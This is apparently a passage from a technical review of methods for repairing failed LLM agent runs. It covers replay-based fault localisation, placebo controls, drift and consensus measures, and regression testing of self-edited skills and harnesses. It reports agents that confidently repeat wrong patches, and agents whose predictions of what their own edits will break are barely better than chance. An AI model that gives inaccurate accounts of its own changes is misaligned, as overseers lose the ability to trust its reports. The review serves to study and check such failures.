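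Their algorithm, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, starts from a graph that records which message depends on which:

1. It discards all messages that could not have influenced the failure.
2. It corrects each remaining message by itself, replays what follows, and keeps every correction that succeeds.
3. It then tries pairs, but only if the two messages come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and their effects meet later in the run. It skips any pair that contains a message whose correction already succeeded alone.

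In 90 simulated cases, the algorithm found the complete family every time, using 25.3 replays on average instead of the 56.3 needed to try every message and every pair of messages. It also found all the families in 24 small cases in which four agents, run by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved arithmetic problems. Testing one message at a time missed every case that needed a pair.

The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Li and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they had a correct version of each message to put back. The 90 cases contained only patterns that the algorithm can handle. It returned no answer on 30 further cases, in which one faulty message depended on another. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the connections in the graph, the share of families it fully recovered fell from 100% to 55.2%. Real logs may well lack that many connections.

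A correction can also appear to work by luck. In the arithmetic cases, a correction counted as successful if at least two of three replays succeeded, and chance played little part because the model ran at temperature zero. But on the school maths tasks in *MASIF*, 42.1% of placebo replays succeeded. If every failure had that chance of succeeding on replay, a correction with no effect would pass the two-out-of-three test about 38% of the time, and the family would include many irrelevant messages.

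Dropping parts one by one could still be a useful check on a single repair. It would remove any of GPT-4o's six checks that the tests don't need, probably including the harmful one. But it can't distinguish between {2} and {5} in the refund case, because both are minimal.

### One changed number, two different policies

The faulty refund function from the discussion of test feedback pays half `if days > 14:` and fails one of its three tests, the one at 20 days. Changing 14 to 30 fixes the function. Changing 14 to 20 also makes all three tests pass, but customers who return something after 21 to 30 days still get half. Both edits replace one number, so every text-based measure gives them the same score.

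Ho and colleagues found a real case of this kind. The correct repair changed 30 to 29 in a calculation of where to write part of a timestamp. GPT-4o edited the same expression but replaced the calculation with the buffer's total length, which is right only when that part of the timestamp has nine digits, as it did in the test. In the repeated bug-fixing experiments, small edits did more damage than rewriting the whole file.

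Research on program repair has long distinguished syntactic distance from semantic distance. *Program Repair via Direct State Manipulation* (2018) measures syntactic distance by counting the edits to a program's structure. Its example of a semantic distance is the sum of the differences between variables' values as the old and new programs run. Changing `i = 1` to `i = 0` is a single edit, but the semantic distance grows for as long as the variables' values differ.

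*Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a simpler version, which counts the inputs on which the old and new conditions give different answers and prefers the patch with the lower count. For whole days, `days > 20` differs from the old condition on 6 inputs (days 15 to 20), while `days > 30` differs on 16. The rule would choose `days > 20`, which is the wrong patch, because the correct one changes more wrong refunds. A behavioural measure therefore has to separate changes to wrong results from changes to right ones. Neither patch changes a refund that was already correct, so neither causes drift in that sense, but `days > 20` leaves the fault in place for days 21 to 30.

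### How far an edit can spread

An edit's position in an agent's trace can matter more than its length, because a new search query can affect every later step, while a new final message has no later steps to affect.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a formula for this spread. If one randomly chosen action in a plan breaks, the average number of actions that need checking, including the broken one, is

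1 + R / n

where n is the number of actions and R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through others. If each of the six steps of the refund depends on all the earlier ones, R is 15 and the average is 3.5 steps. If the same six steps formed two independent chains of three, R would be 6 and the average would be 2. The same count gives the largest number of steps that an edit can affect. The actual number may be lower, because a replacement with the same effect leaves the later steps valid.

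Planning researchers measure how much a plan changes using plan stability, the difference between an original plan and its replacement. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) traces the idea to work from 2006. One version counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. In an experiment from that work, as Tewari reports, repairing a plan changed 8.9% of its first-step actions, while planning from scratch changed 66.0%. In a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, repair changed one or two items of the itinerary and a new plan changed six to nine. Local repair preserved more of the plan in these cases, but the measure doesn't show whether the preserved parts were worth keeping. In the refund example, the superficial patch at step 5 would score better on this measure too.

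### Comparing what the agent does afterwards

Two measures from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) can compare an agent's tool calls before and after a repair. Tool sequence similarity is based on the edit distance between the two ordered lists of tool names. Argument consistency compares the inputs at each step by dividing the number of inputs the two runs share by the number of distinct inputs across both. If two runs both refund order 41035, but one pays €60 and the other €120, their tool sequences are identical. The argument consistency of the payment step is 1/3, because the runs share only the order number out of three distinct inputs.

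Yagubyan measured how much these scores vary without repair. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each did 19 short tasks ten times at temperature 1. Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. A repaired run with a tool sequence similarity of 0.87 to the original therefore differs no more on that measure than an ordinary second run does on average.

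Groups of runs with similar tool sequences also succeeded more often, in 90.2% of cases compared with 61.2% for the rest, while argument consistency was not significantly related to success. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless. That rule would be dangerous for refunds, because the refund amount is an argument. Many of the differences in the study were probably harmless, such as the wording of a search or the format of a date, and they could hide a few that matter.

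Other trace measures also miss some changes. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) defines one that compares only which kinds of action occur in each run, ignoring order and repetition, so a run that pays the same refund twice still gets a perfect score. A second measure in the paper compares the ordered sequence and would give 0.83 if the duplicate turned five calls into six. Neither would detect a wrong amount. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) train a measure to predict at each turn how far future behaviour will diverge. This might let a repair loop estimate an edit's effect before the run ends, but they developed it for repeated runs from identical states.

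The most relevant comparisons for a shop are the final state of its database and the results on other tickets. The table shows what each measure can miss and where researchers have tried it:

| What to compare | What it can miss | Where it has evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names in order | A wrong amount | Repeated runs without a repair |
| Kinds of action used | A duplicated payment | Repeated runs without a repair |
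| Actions kept in the plan | Whether they were worth keeping | Repairs of plans |
| Final database | Harm that leaves no entry there | Repairs in *ReplayRCA*, as pass or fail |
| Output on other inputs | Inputs that nobody tries | Repairs of code |

The next step is to apply the tool-based measures to repaired runs together with a placebo replay. If a repaired run has a tool sequence similarity of 0.75 to the original, and placebo replays from the same step average 0.87, then the repair accounts for about 0.12 of the difference and ordinary variation accounts for the rest. Someone would still have to look at the changed calls, because some of them may be changes the repair was meant to make.

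## Who should decide that a repair is good?

Measures of size and behaviour describe what a repair changed, but someone or something still has to accept or reject it. A single verdict can be wrong, so many methods look for agreement. That word covers different situations, and each can go wrong in the refund case:

| What agrees | In the refund | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several models, on the faulty step | All of them blame the search at step 2 | The replacement query may find the old policy again |
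| Several replays of one repair | The customer gets €120 every time | The agent might have paid €120 without the repair |
| Several repairs, on the change | Five attempts all "correct" the refund to €60 | All five may rely on the outdated page |

### A score that mixes a replay with two opinions

CausalFlow combines the result of its replays with the opinions of critics. One agent proposes a step as the cause of the failure, a second criticises the proposal, and a third criticises both. Each critic agrees, partly agrees or disagrees, and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. The three answers count as a = 1, 0.5 and 0. Bonagiri and colleagues then calculate

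consensus = (CRS + c₁a₁ + c₂a₂) / 3

where CRS is the causal responsibility score, which is 1 if some replacement of the step led to success. A score of at least 0.5 confirms the step. A step that flips the outcome therefore has 0.33 before either critic answers, and the critics' two products must add up to at least 0.5:

| First critic | Second critic | Consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, confidence 0.9 | Agrees, confidence 0.8 | 0.90 | Confirmed |
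| Partly agrees, confidence 0.5 | Partly agrees, confidence 0.5 | 0.50 | Confirmed |
| Agrees, confidence 0.5 | Disagrees, confidence 1.0 | 0.50 | Confirmed |
| Agrees, confidence 0.4 | Disagrees, confidence 0.1 | 0.47 | Rejected |

In the third row, the step passes although one critic is certain that it isn't the cause. The formula counts a disagreement as zero, however confident the critic is. Averages have this weakness in general. *VERDICT* (2026), a method in which several agents check steps of multimodal reasoning, gives an example of two panels with the same mean score. A weighted average accepts both, although the judges in one panel disagree much more. *VERDICT* therefore also measures how far the judges are from converging.

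In CausalFlow's experiment, 65% of flagged steps remained after the critics reviewed them, but this figure covers only GSM8K. The paper explains that the other benchmarks have programs that give a definite result, but this is true only of the coding tasks. A language model judged the outcome on the two browsing benchmarks, so a second opinion would have been most useful there. If a model also predicted the outcomes on GSM8K, as the experiment's description states, all three terms of the consensus score are opinions of language models.

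Bonagiri and colleagues don't compare repairs at confirmed steps with repairs at rejected ones, so we can't tell from the 65% whether the critics removed lucky successes or good repairs.

The consensus score also doesn't measure drift, because it applies to the step and not to the replacement. A small edit and a sweeping one at step 2 would have the same score.

### Reading the same trace again

Adding more critics has limited value if all of them read the same trace. *VERSE* includes a proof of this for a simple case. A failure has one of two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and each cause needs a different repair. The overlap β describes how poorly the evidence separates the causes. It is 1 if the evidence is equally likely under both and 0 if it reveals the cause. If further reviews only reanalyse that evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

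λ(1 − λ)β²

Suppose the €60 refund is equally likely to come from the outdated page or from a misreading of the current one, and the trace leaves an overlap of 0.8 between the two explanations. Critics will then choose the wrong repair at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 16% of the time, however many of them read the trace.

Running something can add new evidence. If each of n checks has an overlap of ρ, the best possible decision rule is wrong at most ½βρⁿ of the time. In the example, two checks with an overlap of 0.5 each lower this limit to 10%.

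The 16% is the minimum for an ideal reader, and real models may be far above it, so a second critic can still catch something the first missed. In *VERSE*'s test with planted errors, a model that read the traces named the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time.

### How often does a useless change win the vote?

Replays supply new evidence, but chance can win a vote among them. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, give the acceptance rule of DoVer, the method that tests one guessed step, as two successes in three replays. If a change has no effect and the run succeeds by itself with probability q, it passes this rule with probability

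3q²(1 − q) + q³

At the 27.7% that Canale and Soulis measured for placebo replays from a random step, a useless change passes about 19% of the time. The table compares this with other rules, and with the 3.5% they measured from the first irreversible action:

| Rule | Useless change, q = 3.5% | Useless change, q = 27.7% | Repair that works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in one replay | 3.5% | 28% | 60% |
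| At least one in three | 10% | 62% | 94% |
| At least two in three | 0.4% | 19% | 65% |
| Two in two | 0.1% | 8% | 36% |

The 19% figure is correct if every failure has the same chance of recovering. If half of the failures recovered 55.4% of the time and the rest never did, the average recovery rate would still be 27.7%, but useless changes would pass the two-in-three rule 29% of the time.

*VERSE*, which edits an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and workflow around the model), uses the last rule in the table. In the logs of its experiments, half of the changes in outcome on validation tasks did not reappear on a rerun, so one success isn't enough. However, the stricter rule would almost two-thirds of the time reject a repair that works 60% of the time. That is a serious drawback when rescuing a single refund, where any success would do, but the rule makes more sense for a change to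 the harness, which affects every later ticket.

A stricter vote helps only a little when good repairs are rare. In *VERSE*'s logs, only 17 of 170 tests of a draft edit found that it fixed a failing task it was meant to fix. Suppose that one proposed repair in ten works 60% of the time and the other nine have no effect. If q, the chance that a useless repair passes a single replay, is 27.7%, then 72% of the repairs that pass the two-in-three rule are useless. The two-in-two rule lowers this only to 66%. If q is 3.5%, only about 5% of the repairs that pass the two-in-three rule are useless. A vote is therefore weak evidence until someone has measured q with a placebo replay.

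### A repair can suit one agent and fail another

Voting as described above assumes that the same agent runs the replays and finishes the task. Developers may instead test repairs with a stronger model, or with the same model at temperature zero. Liao and Liang measured what is lost through this substitution. They use "executor" to mean everything that carries out the rest of the run, including the model, the prompt, the record of earlier steps and the sampling settings.

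Here is a constructed case. Two repairs are available at step 2 of the refund. One lists all policy documents, and the other opens the current policy directly. A strong model picks the right document from a list, but the shop's small model often opens the old one again:

| Action at step 2 | Success, small model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 20% | 40% |
| List all policy documents | 30% | 95% |
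| Open the current policy | 80% | 90% |

Tested with the strong model, the list looks slightly better, with a net gain of 55 points against 50. For the small model, the list gains 10 points and the current policy gains 60. Choosing with the strong model therefore costs the shop 50 points. Liao and Liang call the average of this difference over many failures the selection loss:

selection loss = average of [R(own choice) − R(evaluator's choice)]

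R is the net gain for the deployed agent, measured on runs that neither choice used. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They took 60 failed runs of an agent, without checking whether any repair could help, and chose one position from the early, middle and late part of each run.
2. At each position, they collected alternative actions. Language models proposed most of them. One came from hidden information about the task, and one was random.
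3. The agent continued ten times from each alternative and from its original action. Half of the runs served to choose a repair and the other half to score it.
4. Other evaluators chose from the same alternatives, and the agent's own runs scored their choices too.

The agents included Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives each purchase a reward between 0 and 1. The table shows how much the chosen repairs helped the 7B agent:

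| Who tested the repairs | Runs per candidate | Gain in success, ALFWorld | Gain in reward, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B agent | 1 | 0.63 | 0.072 |
| The 7B agent | 5 | 0.82 | 0.146 |
| The 7B agent at temperature zero | 1 | 0.69 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.75 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 0.57 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20 | 0.63 | 0.091 |

With five runs per candidate, choosing with the 14B model lowers success probability by 0.25 in ALFWorld and reward by 0.07 in WebShop. Careful selection adds less over a random choice in WebShop, so the loss there is 45% of that gain, compared with 36% in ALFWorld. More runs of the 14B model didn't solve the problem. In ALFWorld, twenty runs per candidate were about as useful as a single run of the 7B agent.

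Part of the loss comes from the stronger model often succeeding without any repair. Its net gains are then all close to zero, so they don't show which repair the weaker agent needs. But the loss was still 0.17 in the 41 failures where the 14B model usually failed from the relevant position without help.

The two models can also need opposite repairs. Liao and Liang reran both repairs on 37 failures for which the models had chosen different ones. The 7B model gained 33 points more from its own earlier choice than from the 14B model's, while the 14B model gained 18 points more from its own. In one household task, going to the fridge was the best repair at step 0 for the 7B model and at step 20 for the 14B model. Because Liao and Liang picked these failures for the disagreement, the result shows that such reversals exist but not how common they are.

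A newer version of the same agent can be an even worse substitute for choosing repairs. Liao and Liang trained the 7B agent for one round on repairs that had worked for it, then used the trained versions to choose repairs for the original. The loss was between 0.55 and 0.60, and the trained versions barely distinguished between repairs whose value differed greatly for the original agent. A shop that tests repairs on a newer version could therefore choose badly for the version still answering customers.

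Substitutes did much better when they only had to choose an action at a given position. In ALFWorld, the 14B model and Llama picked the same action as the 7B agent's own runs in 86% to 90% of cases where they recommended a repair. Choosing the position was harder. On another set of ALFWorld failures, the 14B model's best position matched the 7B agent's in 32% of cases, while the best positions from two halves of the 7B agent's own runs matched each other in 62%.

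All the deployed agents in the study were small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and every environment could return to an earlier state. In a fourth environment, *τ²-bench*, a 4B model's choices lowered a 2B agent's performance by only 0.03. But even good choices improved on random ones by only 0.10, so Liao and Liang consider the result too weak to confirm or rule out a mismatch.

### Accepting a repair is easier than choosing the best one

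Liao and Liang also tested published acceptance rules, on failures where preliminary runs had shown that some one-step repair helped. The gridworld is a small maze with a key, a locked door and a trap. Every method in the table except the last used the deployed agent's own runs:

| How to choose the repair | Loss, gridworld | Loss, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three replays succeed (DoVer) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
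| A single replay succeeds (CausalFlow) | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Earliest step with a single success (AgenTracer) | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Highest net gain in three runs per candidate | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| A reasoning model reads the log and picks | 0.06 | 0.53 |

The three acceptance rules lose between 0.23 and 0.58 because they don't rank the repairs they accept. A repair that succeeds twice in three tries counts as much as one that always succeeds. Comparing net gains over three runs avoids most of the loss. Liao and Liang applied only the acceptance rules to their own candidates, so these figures don't measure the losses of the complete methods. Selecting failures that a single step could repair also makes larger losses possible.

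The last row depends on what the log contains. In the gridworld, the reader can see everything, but in ALFWorld the log doesn't show what is inside closed cupboards. When the researchers told the model what was inside them, it picked the right kind of action in all 30 cases but the best position in only 47%, and its loss fell to 0.19.

A person had similar trouble. One of the study's co-authors, who was new to ALFWorld, read the logs of the 60 unselected failures and chose a repair for each. These repairs raised the agent's success by 0.34, compared with 0.82 when repairs were chosen using the agent's own runs. Only one inexperienced reader was tested, so we don't know how an expert would do.

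Running the deployed agent a few times per candidate recovers most of the loss, but it takes many runs. Each failure has about 18 candidates plus the original actions, so running each five times took 107 runs per repair. On the unselected ALFWorld failures, running each three times lost only 0.02 compared with five, but still takes about 64 runs per repair.

Liao and Liang tried a procedure that needs less computation on the same failures. A stronger model picked one step and proposed two actions for it, and the 7B agent tried each action three times. Applying the first proposal without a test gained 0.22, while requiring two successes in three gained 0.32. Testing each proposal with a single run at temperature zero gained almost as much, 0.31. Picking the better of the two proposals in hindsight would have gained 0.37, so further testing could add little. The two-in-three rule works reasonably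 well here because it only has to separate good proposals from bad ones. It does badly when it has to choose among many acceptable repairs.

### The models agree on the step

Agreement between models gives some indication of where to repair a run. In ReplayRCA, the benchmark that subtracts the placebo, two diagnosing models chose the same step 62% of the time. That is close to the limit set by the models' randomness, since GPT-6 Luna, sampled twice, chose the same step both times on 74% of the failures. When a model chose the step that most of the others had chosen, the net gain averaged 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 points for other steps.

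This comparison doesn't prove that following the majority improves a repair. The models are more likely to agree when the mistake behind a failure is obvious, and those failures are probably easier to repair too.

The model that agrees with the majority most often also isn't necessarily the best at repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the majority step on 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but came eighth of 13 in net gain. Across all the models, the rank correlation between agreement and net gain was 0.43. Canale and Soulis conclude that agreeing about the error and being able to repair it are different abilities. They probably are, but the correlation is weak evidence for this, because the ranking by net gain is unreliable (split-half reliability 0.47), which would lower the correlation even if the two abilities were closely related.

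Models that agree on a step can also disagree on what to do there. In the case of the faulty email to a customer, three Claude models all went back to step 34 and looked up an order. Two looked up the same order, and the agent succeeded in three of five runs. The third looked up a different order, and the agent succeeded in one of five. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but a label that records only the step would be the same for all three diagnoses.

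### The same wrong patch five times

Agreement on the change itself seems like stronger evidence, because independent attempts are unlikely to make the same random mistake. Misunderstandings aren't random, though. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each. On many tasks, a model submitted a patch every time and failed the tests every time:

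| Model | Tasks with five wrong patches | Text similarity of those patches | Text similarity of patches on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7 of 50 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 19 of 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 50 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 of 50 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In one task, a Python library silently converted certain tables of data to another type. The correct fix removed the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning. GPT-5 misunderstood the task in the same way, and all five of its patches failed too.

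Mehta describes the wrong patches for a task as nearly identical, but the evidence is weaker than the example suggests. Mehta compared them with patches for unrelated tasks, which have a similarity of about 0.01. Any two attempts at the same bug tend to edit the same file and so look more alike than that. If both similarity columns use the same measure, then for three of the four models, repeated failures were slightly less alike than the model's patches in general. Similarity therefore does little to distinguish right patches from wrong ones, which is a problem for any rule that accepts the most common repair.

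Asking a different model to judge the repair helps only partly. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models produced five wrong patches each, and eight tasks were not solved by any model in any run. On another 16 tasks, only one model failed this way, so a second model could have exposed the mistake. All four models now have successors, so the counts are out of date.

On the table conversion bug, five replays checked by the project's tests would all fail, and nobody would accept the patch. But the patch might win a vote among five repeated patches.

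### When disagreement is useful

If agreement can come from a shared mistake, some disagreement may be worth keeping. *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of agents and distinguishes general differences between them from conflicts over a fact that the task depends on. General differences consistently raised the success rate, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the agents exploring more solutions before settling on one.

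*When Disagreements Elicit Robustness* created conflicts over important facts by giving agents false information, either in the prompt or by altering the model. This substantially lowered success on questions that needed one particular chain of facts. It did little harm in programming, where the agents often found a solution that avoided the false fact. The programming teams consisted of a manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code, all based on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

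Agents in the study weren't asked to judge repairs, but the distinction may help interpret disagreement among critics. Critics who disagree about whether to change the search, the reasoning or the payment may all be right, and replays can compare the options. If they disagree about whether the customer is owed €60 or €120, at least one of them is wrong about the policy. Someone then has to check the current policy, because averaging the critics' confidence won't settle the amount, and neither will replays whose verifier checks for the wrong one.

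## What happens to behaviour that was already correct, and to later tasks?

A repair loop needs a trigger. A trigger that misses a failure leaves it in place, and one that fires on a correct run exposes good work to an unnecessary repair. Cao and colleagues found that the checks in Codex's programs missed most failures in four of five domains. They also tested whether Codex could repair the missed failures without being told what had changed. It repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest (an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers), all 37 in a simulated computing service, and all 55 in AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report. "Repaired" means that the program regained at least half of its original performance. In Seaquest, repaired programs averaged 81% of their original performance, up from 5% before repair.

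A check can be correct and still miss the failure. One Seaquest program checked that touching a diver added one diver to the submarine's load. The environment then changed so that divers swam away, and the submarine never touched one again. The check raised no alarm because it only applied when a diver was touched, even though the program was rescuing nobody. Similarly, an agent that checks each refund against the policy page it has just opened misses the error, because €60 matches the outdated page.

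Cao and colleagues also replayed ten-day deployments in which Seaquest changed before the fourth day, with at most one repair session each. Without a repair, the failing programs scored 35% of their normal ten-day total. They scored 46% when their own checks triggered the repair, 81% when the general monitor built from records of normal runs triggered it, and 86% when the repair came on the day of the change. If the programs' own checks had triggered a perfect repairer, the 46% would have risen by only about one percentage point.

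A more sensitive trigger can also start needless repairs. In the simulated service, the general monitor called for a repair in 83% of the changed deployments, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks. If a repair session costs as much as a day of work, the monitor's calls on programs that still worked were a net loss, though it remained the better trigger overall. The harm from a needless call also depends on what the loop does next. False alarms from the live supervisors in *ReplayRCA* did almost no harm, but successful runs on SymFail's web tasks failed about half the time when repeated.

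### A repair call with nothing to repair

To see what a needless repair does, Cao and colleagues called Codex on Seaquest programs although the game had not changed. The mean score rose by 15%, but 4 of the 40 programs lost more than 10% of their score. This sham call is a control for damage, as the placebo replay is for fixes. The higher mean suggests that part of the benefit of a real repair comes from giving the agent another session to improve its program, though that part is small next to the rise from 5% to 81%.

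The four losses are harder to interpret, because scores vary even when a program isn't edited. When the researchers compared separate sets of episodes from the same unchanged programs, 1.5% of the comparisons showed a drop below 0.7. Drops below 0.9 are probably more common, so chance may explain some of the four losses.

Real repairs can also break what a program did in the original environment. For AppWorld, Cao and colleagues counted the repair sessions after which a program fell below half of its old performance there:

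| Model | Sessions that broke the original behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 of 58 | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 of 64 | 22% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 13 of 61 | 21% |
| gemma-4-31B | 13 of 56 | 23% |

Whether this is damage depends on whether the old environment comes back. A program that learns a new date format doesn't need to read the old one unless some apps still use it or somebody reverses the change.

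The repairs also barely helped with other changes. Under those changes, repaired AppWorld programs produced a correct report on 48% of days, compared with 47% before the repair. Each new change would therefore need its own repair and an alarm to start it.

### Repairs that outlive the run

A better search query at step 2 of the refund helps one customer, while a repair stored in the agent's permanent instructions affects every later ticket. Agents can store repairs in prompts, tools, code or skills (written instructions loaded for a certain kind of task).

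*RESKILL* repairs skills in four steps:

1. After a failed run, a model lists possible explanations for the failure, which all start with the same weight.
2. The model proposes patches to the skill file and marks which explanations each patch addresses.
3. An ordinary program picks the patch whose explanations have the largest total weight.
4. The agent tries the same task again with the patched file. If it fails, the model updates the list of explanations and the loop goes back to step 2.

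In one example, an agent had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. It cooled an egg instead and kept examining the mug without picking it up. The two explanations for the failure, wrong object and missing pickup, each had a weight of 0.5. A patch that required picking up the mug before cooling it addressed both and scored 1, so it was selected, and the retry succeeded. If the retry had failed and revealed one new explanation, that explanation would have received a weight of 1 before rescaling. If both old explanations still applied, rescaling would have given the new one a weight of 0.5 and each old one 0.25.

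In *RESKILL*, the final success rate across three small models and two simulated environments was on average 3.7 percentage points higher than when the model wrote a patch directly. But this measure covers only the task that triggered the repair, so the paper gives no damage rate for other tasks. Skills may sometimes hurt performance. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the initial skill file lowered first-attempt success for two of the three models before any repair, from 26.3% to 21.1% and from 13.0% to 9.9%.

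*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) also revises skills only for tasks that failed, and counts how many of those tasks succeed within five rounds. Each revised skill is used only on the task it came from, so this protocol can't measure a damage rate either.

The repair method in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does include cases that already worked. Agents run experiments on the models behind recommendation systems, and a separate repair agent fixes recurring problems in the tools. In one case, a missing software library stopped a training run, and a tool classified this as an error in the model's code. The patch made the tool classify it as an environment problem, so that the system could retry the run.

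To test such a patch, the system runs the old and new versions of the tool on the same archived inputs, which include the failures the patch should fix and successful cases with known answers. The comparison gives both a fix rate and a damage rate, and because the inputs are fixed, a second run can't succeed by luck. The description doesn't include counts, so no damage rate is available.

Instructions need a different test, because a model has to write new output before anyone can tell whether a new instruction helps. On 40 inputs, a revised instruction raised the share of experiment plans that passed a structural check from 37.5% to 95%. Only two plans failed afterwards, so the revision broke at most 2 of the 15 that had passed before, or 13%. But earlier failures on these same inputs had led to the revision, so the result is weak evidence of how the instruction affects plans for other inputs.

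### Can an agent predict what its edit will break?

An agent that edits its own instructions has just read about the failures it wants to fix, but it sees little of the tasks that already work. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a model revised a coding agent's harness over several rounds. Before each new round, it predicted which of 89 command-line tasks its edits would fix and which they might break. It identified 51.4% of the tasks the edits then fixed, but only 11.1% of those they broke. Random guessing would have identified 10.6% and 5.4%, respectively. An agent's assurance that its edit is safe is therefore weak evidence, and the tasks that worked before have to be rerun.

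*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an agent that moves through rooms and carries out tasks there. After the agent practised and edited itself, its success rate on tasks it had not practised rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. When the researchers compared episodes with the same task and random seed, 15.5% of them had changed from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. This means that 27% of the original failures became successes (the fix rate) and 29% of the original successes became failures (the damage rate).

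The edit helped because the agent failed more often than it succeeded. If the edit fixed and broke tasks at the rates seen here, an agent with a starting success rate above 48% would have got worse. Some tasks would probably also switch between success and failure across two runs of the unchanged agent, so the 29% may overstate how much the edit itself broke. The net gain of 3.6 points is more certain, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2.

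Carefully written skills can also hurt individual tasks. As *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) notes, curated skills raised average success in *SkillsBench* (2026) but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. In some, a general recipe replaced a better method the model would have used on its own. In others, the skill pointed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. The drops that *SkillsBench* examines are small, between 1.9 and 7.4 points, so some may be due to chance.

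The benefit for later tasks can also be smaller than it looks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that most edits to a harness stored fixes for particular tasks, such as file paths and command sequences. These saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but rarely turned failures into successes.

### Keeping old tests for every new edit

Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, attach a set of tests to each skill, with eight tests by default. A model writes them from the skill's earlier successes and failures. For a refund skill, they could require that:

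- the customer gets €120 for an order that arrived 20 days ago;
- the agent opens the policy in force before it pays;
- the agent never pays the same refund twice.

An edit that passes every test goes into the skill library. If too many critical tests fail, the system rejects the edit at once. Otherwise, the model gets a few chances to repair it against the same tests.

The test on the agent's steps can catch damage that doesn't show in the final answer. In an example from the paper, an edit gave a search skill a better ranking method but dropped the step that removed duplicate passages. The answers stayed the same on inputs without duplicates. A test that required the missing step failed on other inputs, and the model restored the step while keeping the new ranking method.

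Yi and colleagues measure the effect as erosion, the average success rate on old tasks before an edit minus the rate after it. Across four methods of proposing edits and three benchmarks, the tests left accuracy 8.3 to 11.4 points higher on old tasks and 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on new tasks. Erosion is a net figure, so it isn't strictly a damage rate.

When the tests were set before a repair and left unchanged, 9% of the accepted versions made old behaviour worse, compared with 24% when a model wrote the tests while looking at the new version.

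The method also comes with a bound:

erosion ≤ 1 − coverage

Coverage is the share of old tasks for which passing the tests guarantees the old result. If it is 80%, an accepted edit can lower success on old tasks by at most 20 points, because only the other 20% can get worse. The bound applies to one skill at a time and assumes the tests judge correctly. Coverage was estimated at 71% to 89%, so the maximum loss would still be 11 to 29 points. The measured results are therefore better evidence that the method works.

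Another way to protect old behaviour is to keep lessons out of the first attempt. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) stores each lesson as a small set of additional trained weights, unlike the repair loops discussed so far, which train nothing. The original model stays unchanged and tries every task first, and the system loads a lesson only after a failure. With a reliable verifier, a lesson therefore can't spoil a task that the original model solves. However, a mismatched lesson made the agent perform worse than no lesson.

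Kansal and colleagues also tested whether repairs last. They gave an agent 185 tasks it had previously failed, presenting each task three times and allowing up to two attempts each time. With plain retries, the agent solved 42 tasks at the first encounter and 18 of those at all three. With stored lessons, it solved 52 at the first encounter and 35 of those at all three. The share of first repairs that lasted therefore rose from 42.9% to 67.3%. On the command-line tasks, however, the agent solved only one more task at all three encounters with stored lessons than with plain retries.

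### Can the agent take an edit back?

If an edit turns out to break other tasks, the agent should be able to undo it. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The new configuration contains only the 60, so the agent has to record the 30 before making the change. If no limit existed before, undoing the edit means deleting the setting.

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b write edits to a simulated harness for 600 tasks. Each edit came with instructions for what to record beforehand and how to undo the change. They then applied and reversed each edit in 40 configurations the model had not seen. Twenty resembled the configurations used during development and 20 differed more strongly, and the undo had to succeed in at least 19 of each 20.

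Of the 600 edits, 478 improved the harness, but 197 of those (41%) failed the undo test. The usual remedy, several more tries with feedback on the type of defect, repaired none of the 197. Such feedback had repaired 114 of 120 edits with planted defects. As with reasoning errors, a model's own mistakes were much harder to correct than planted ones.

The natural failures had two main causes. In 143 cases, the commands available for undoing an edit were too limited. For example, they couldn't restore the previous order of a sequence of processing steps. With a larger set of commands, the model repaired 142 of these cases. In another 48 cases, the original commands were sufficient, but the model needed to know exactly which settings were still wrong. With this information, it repaired 38 of them, compared with none before.

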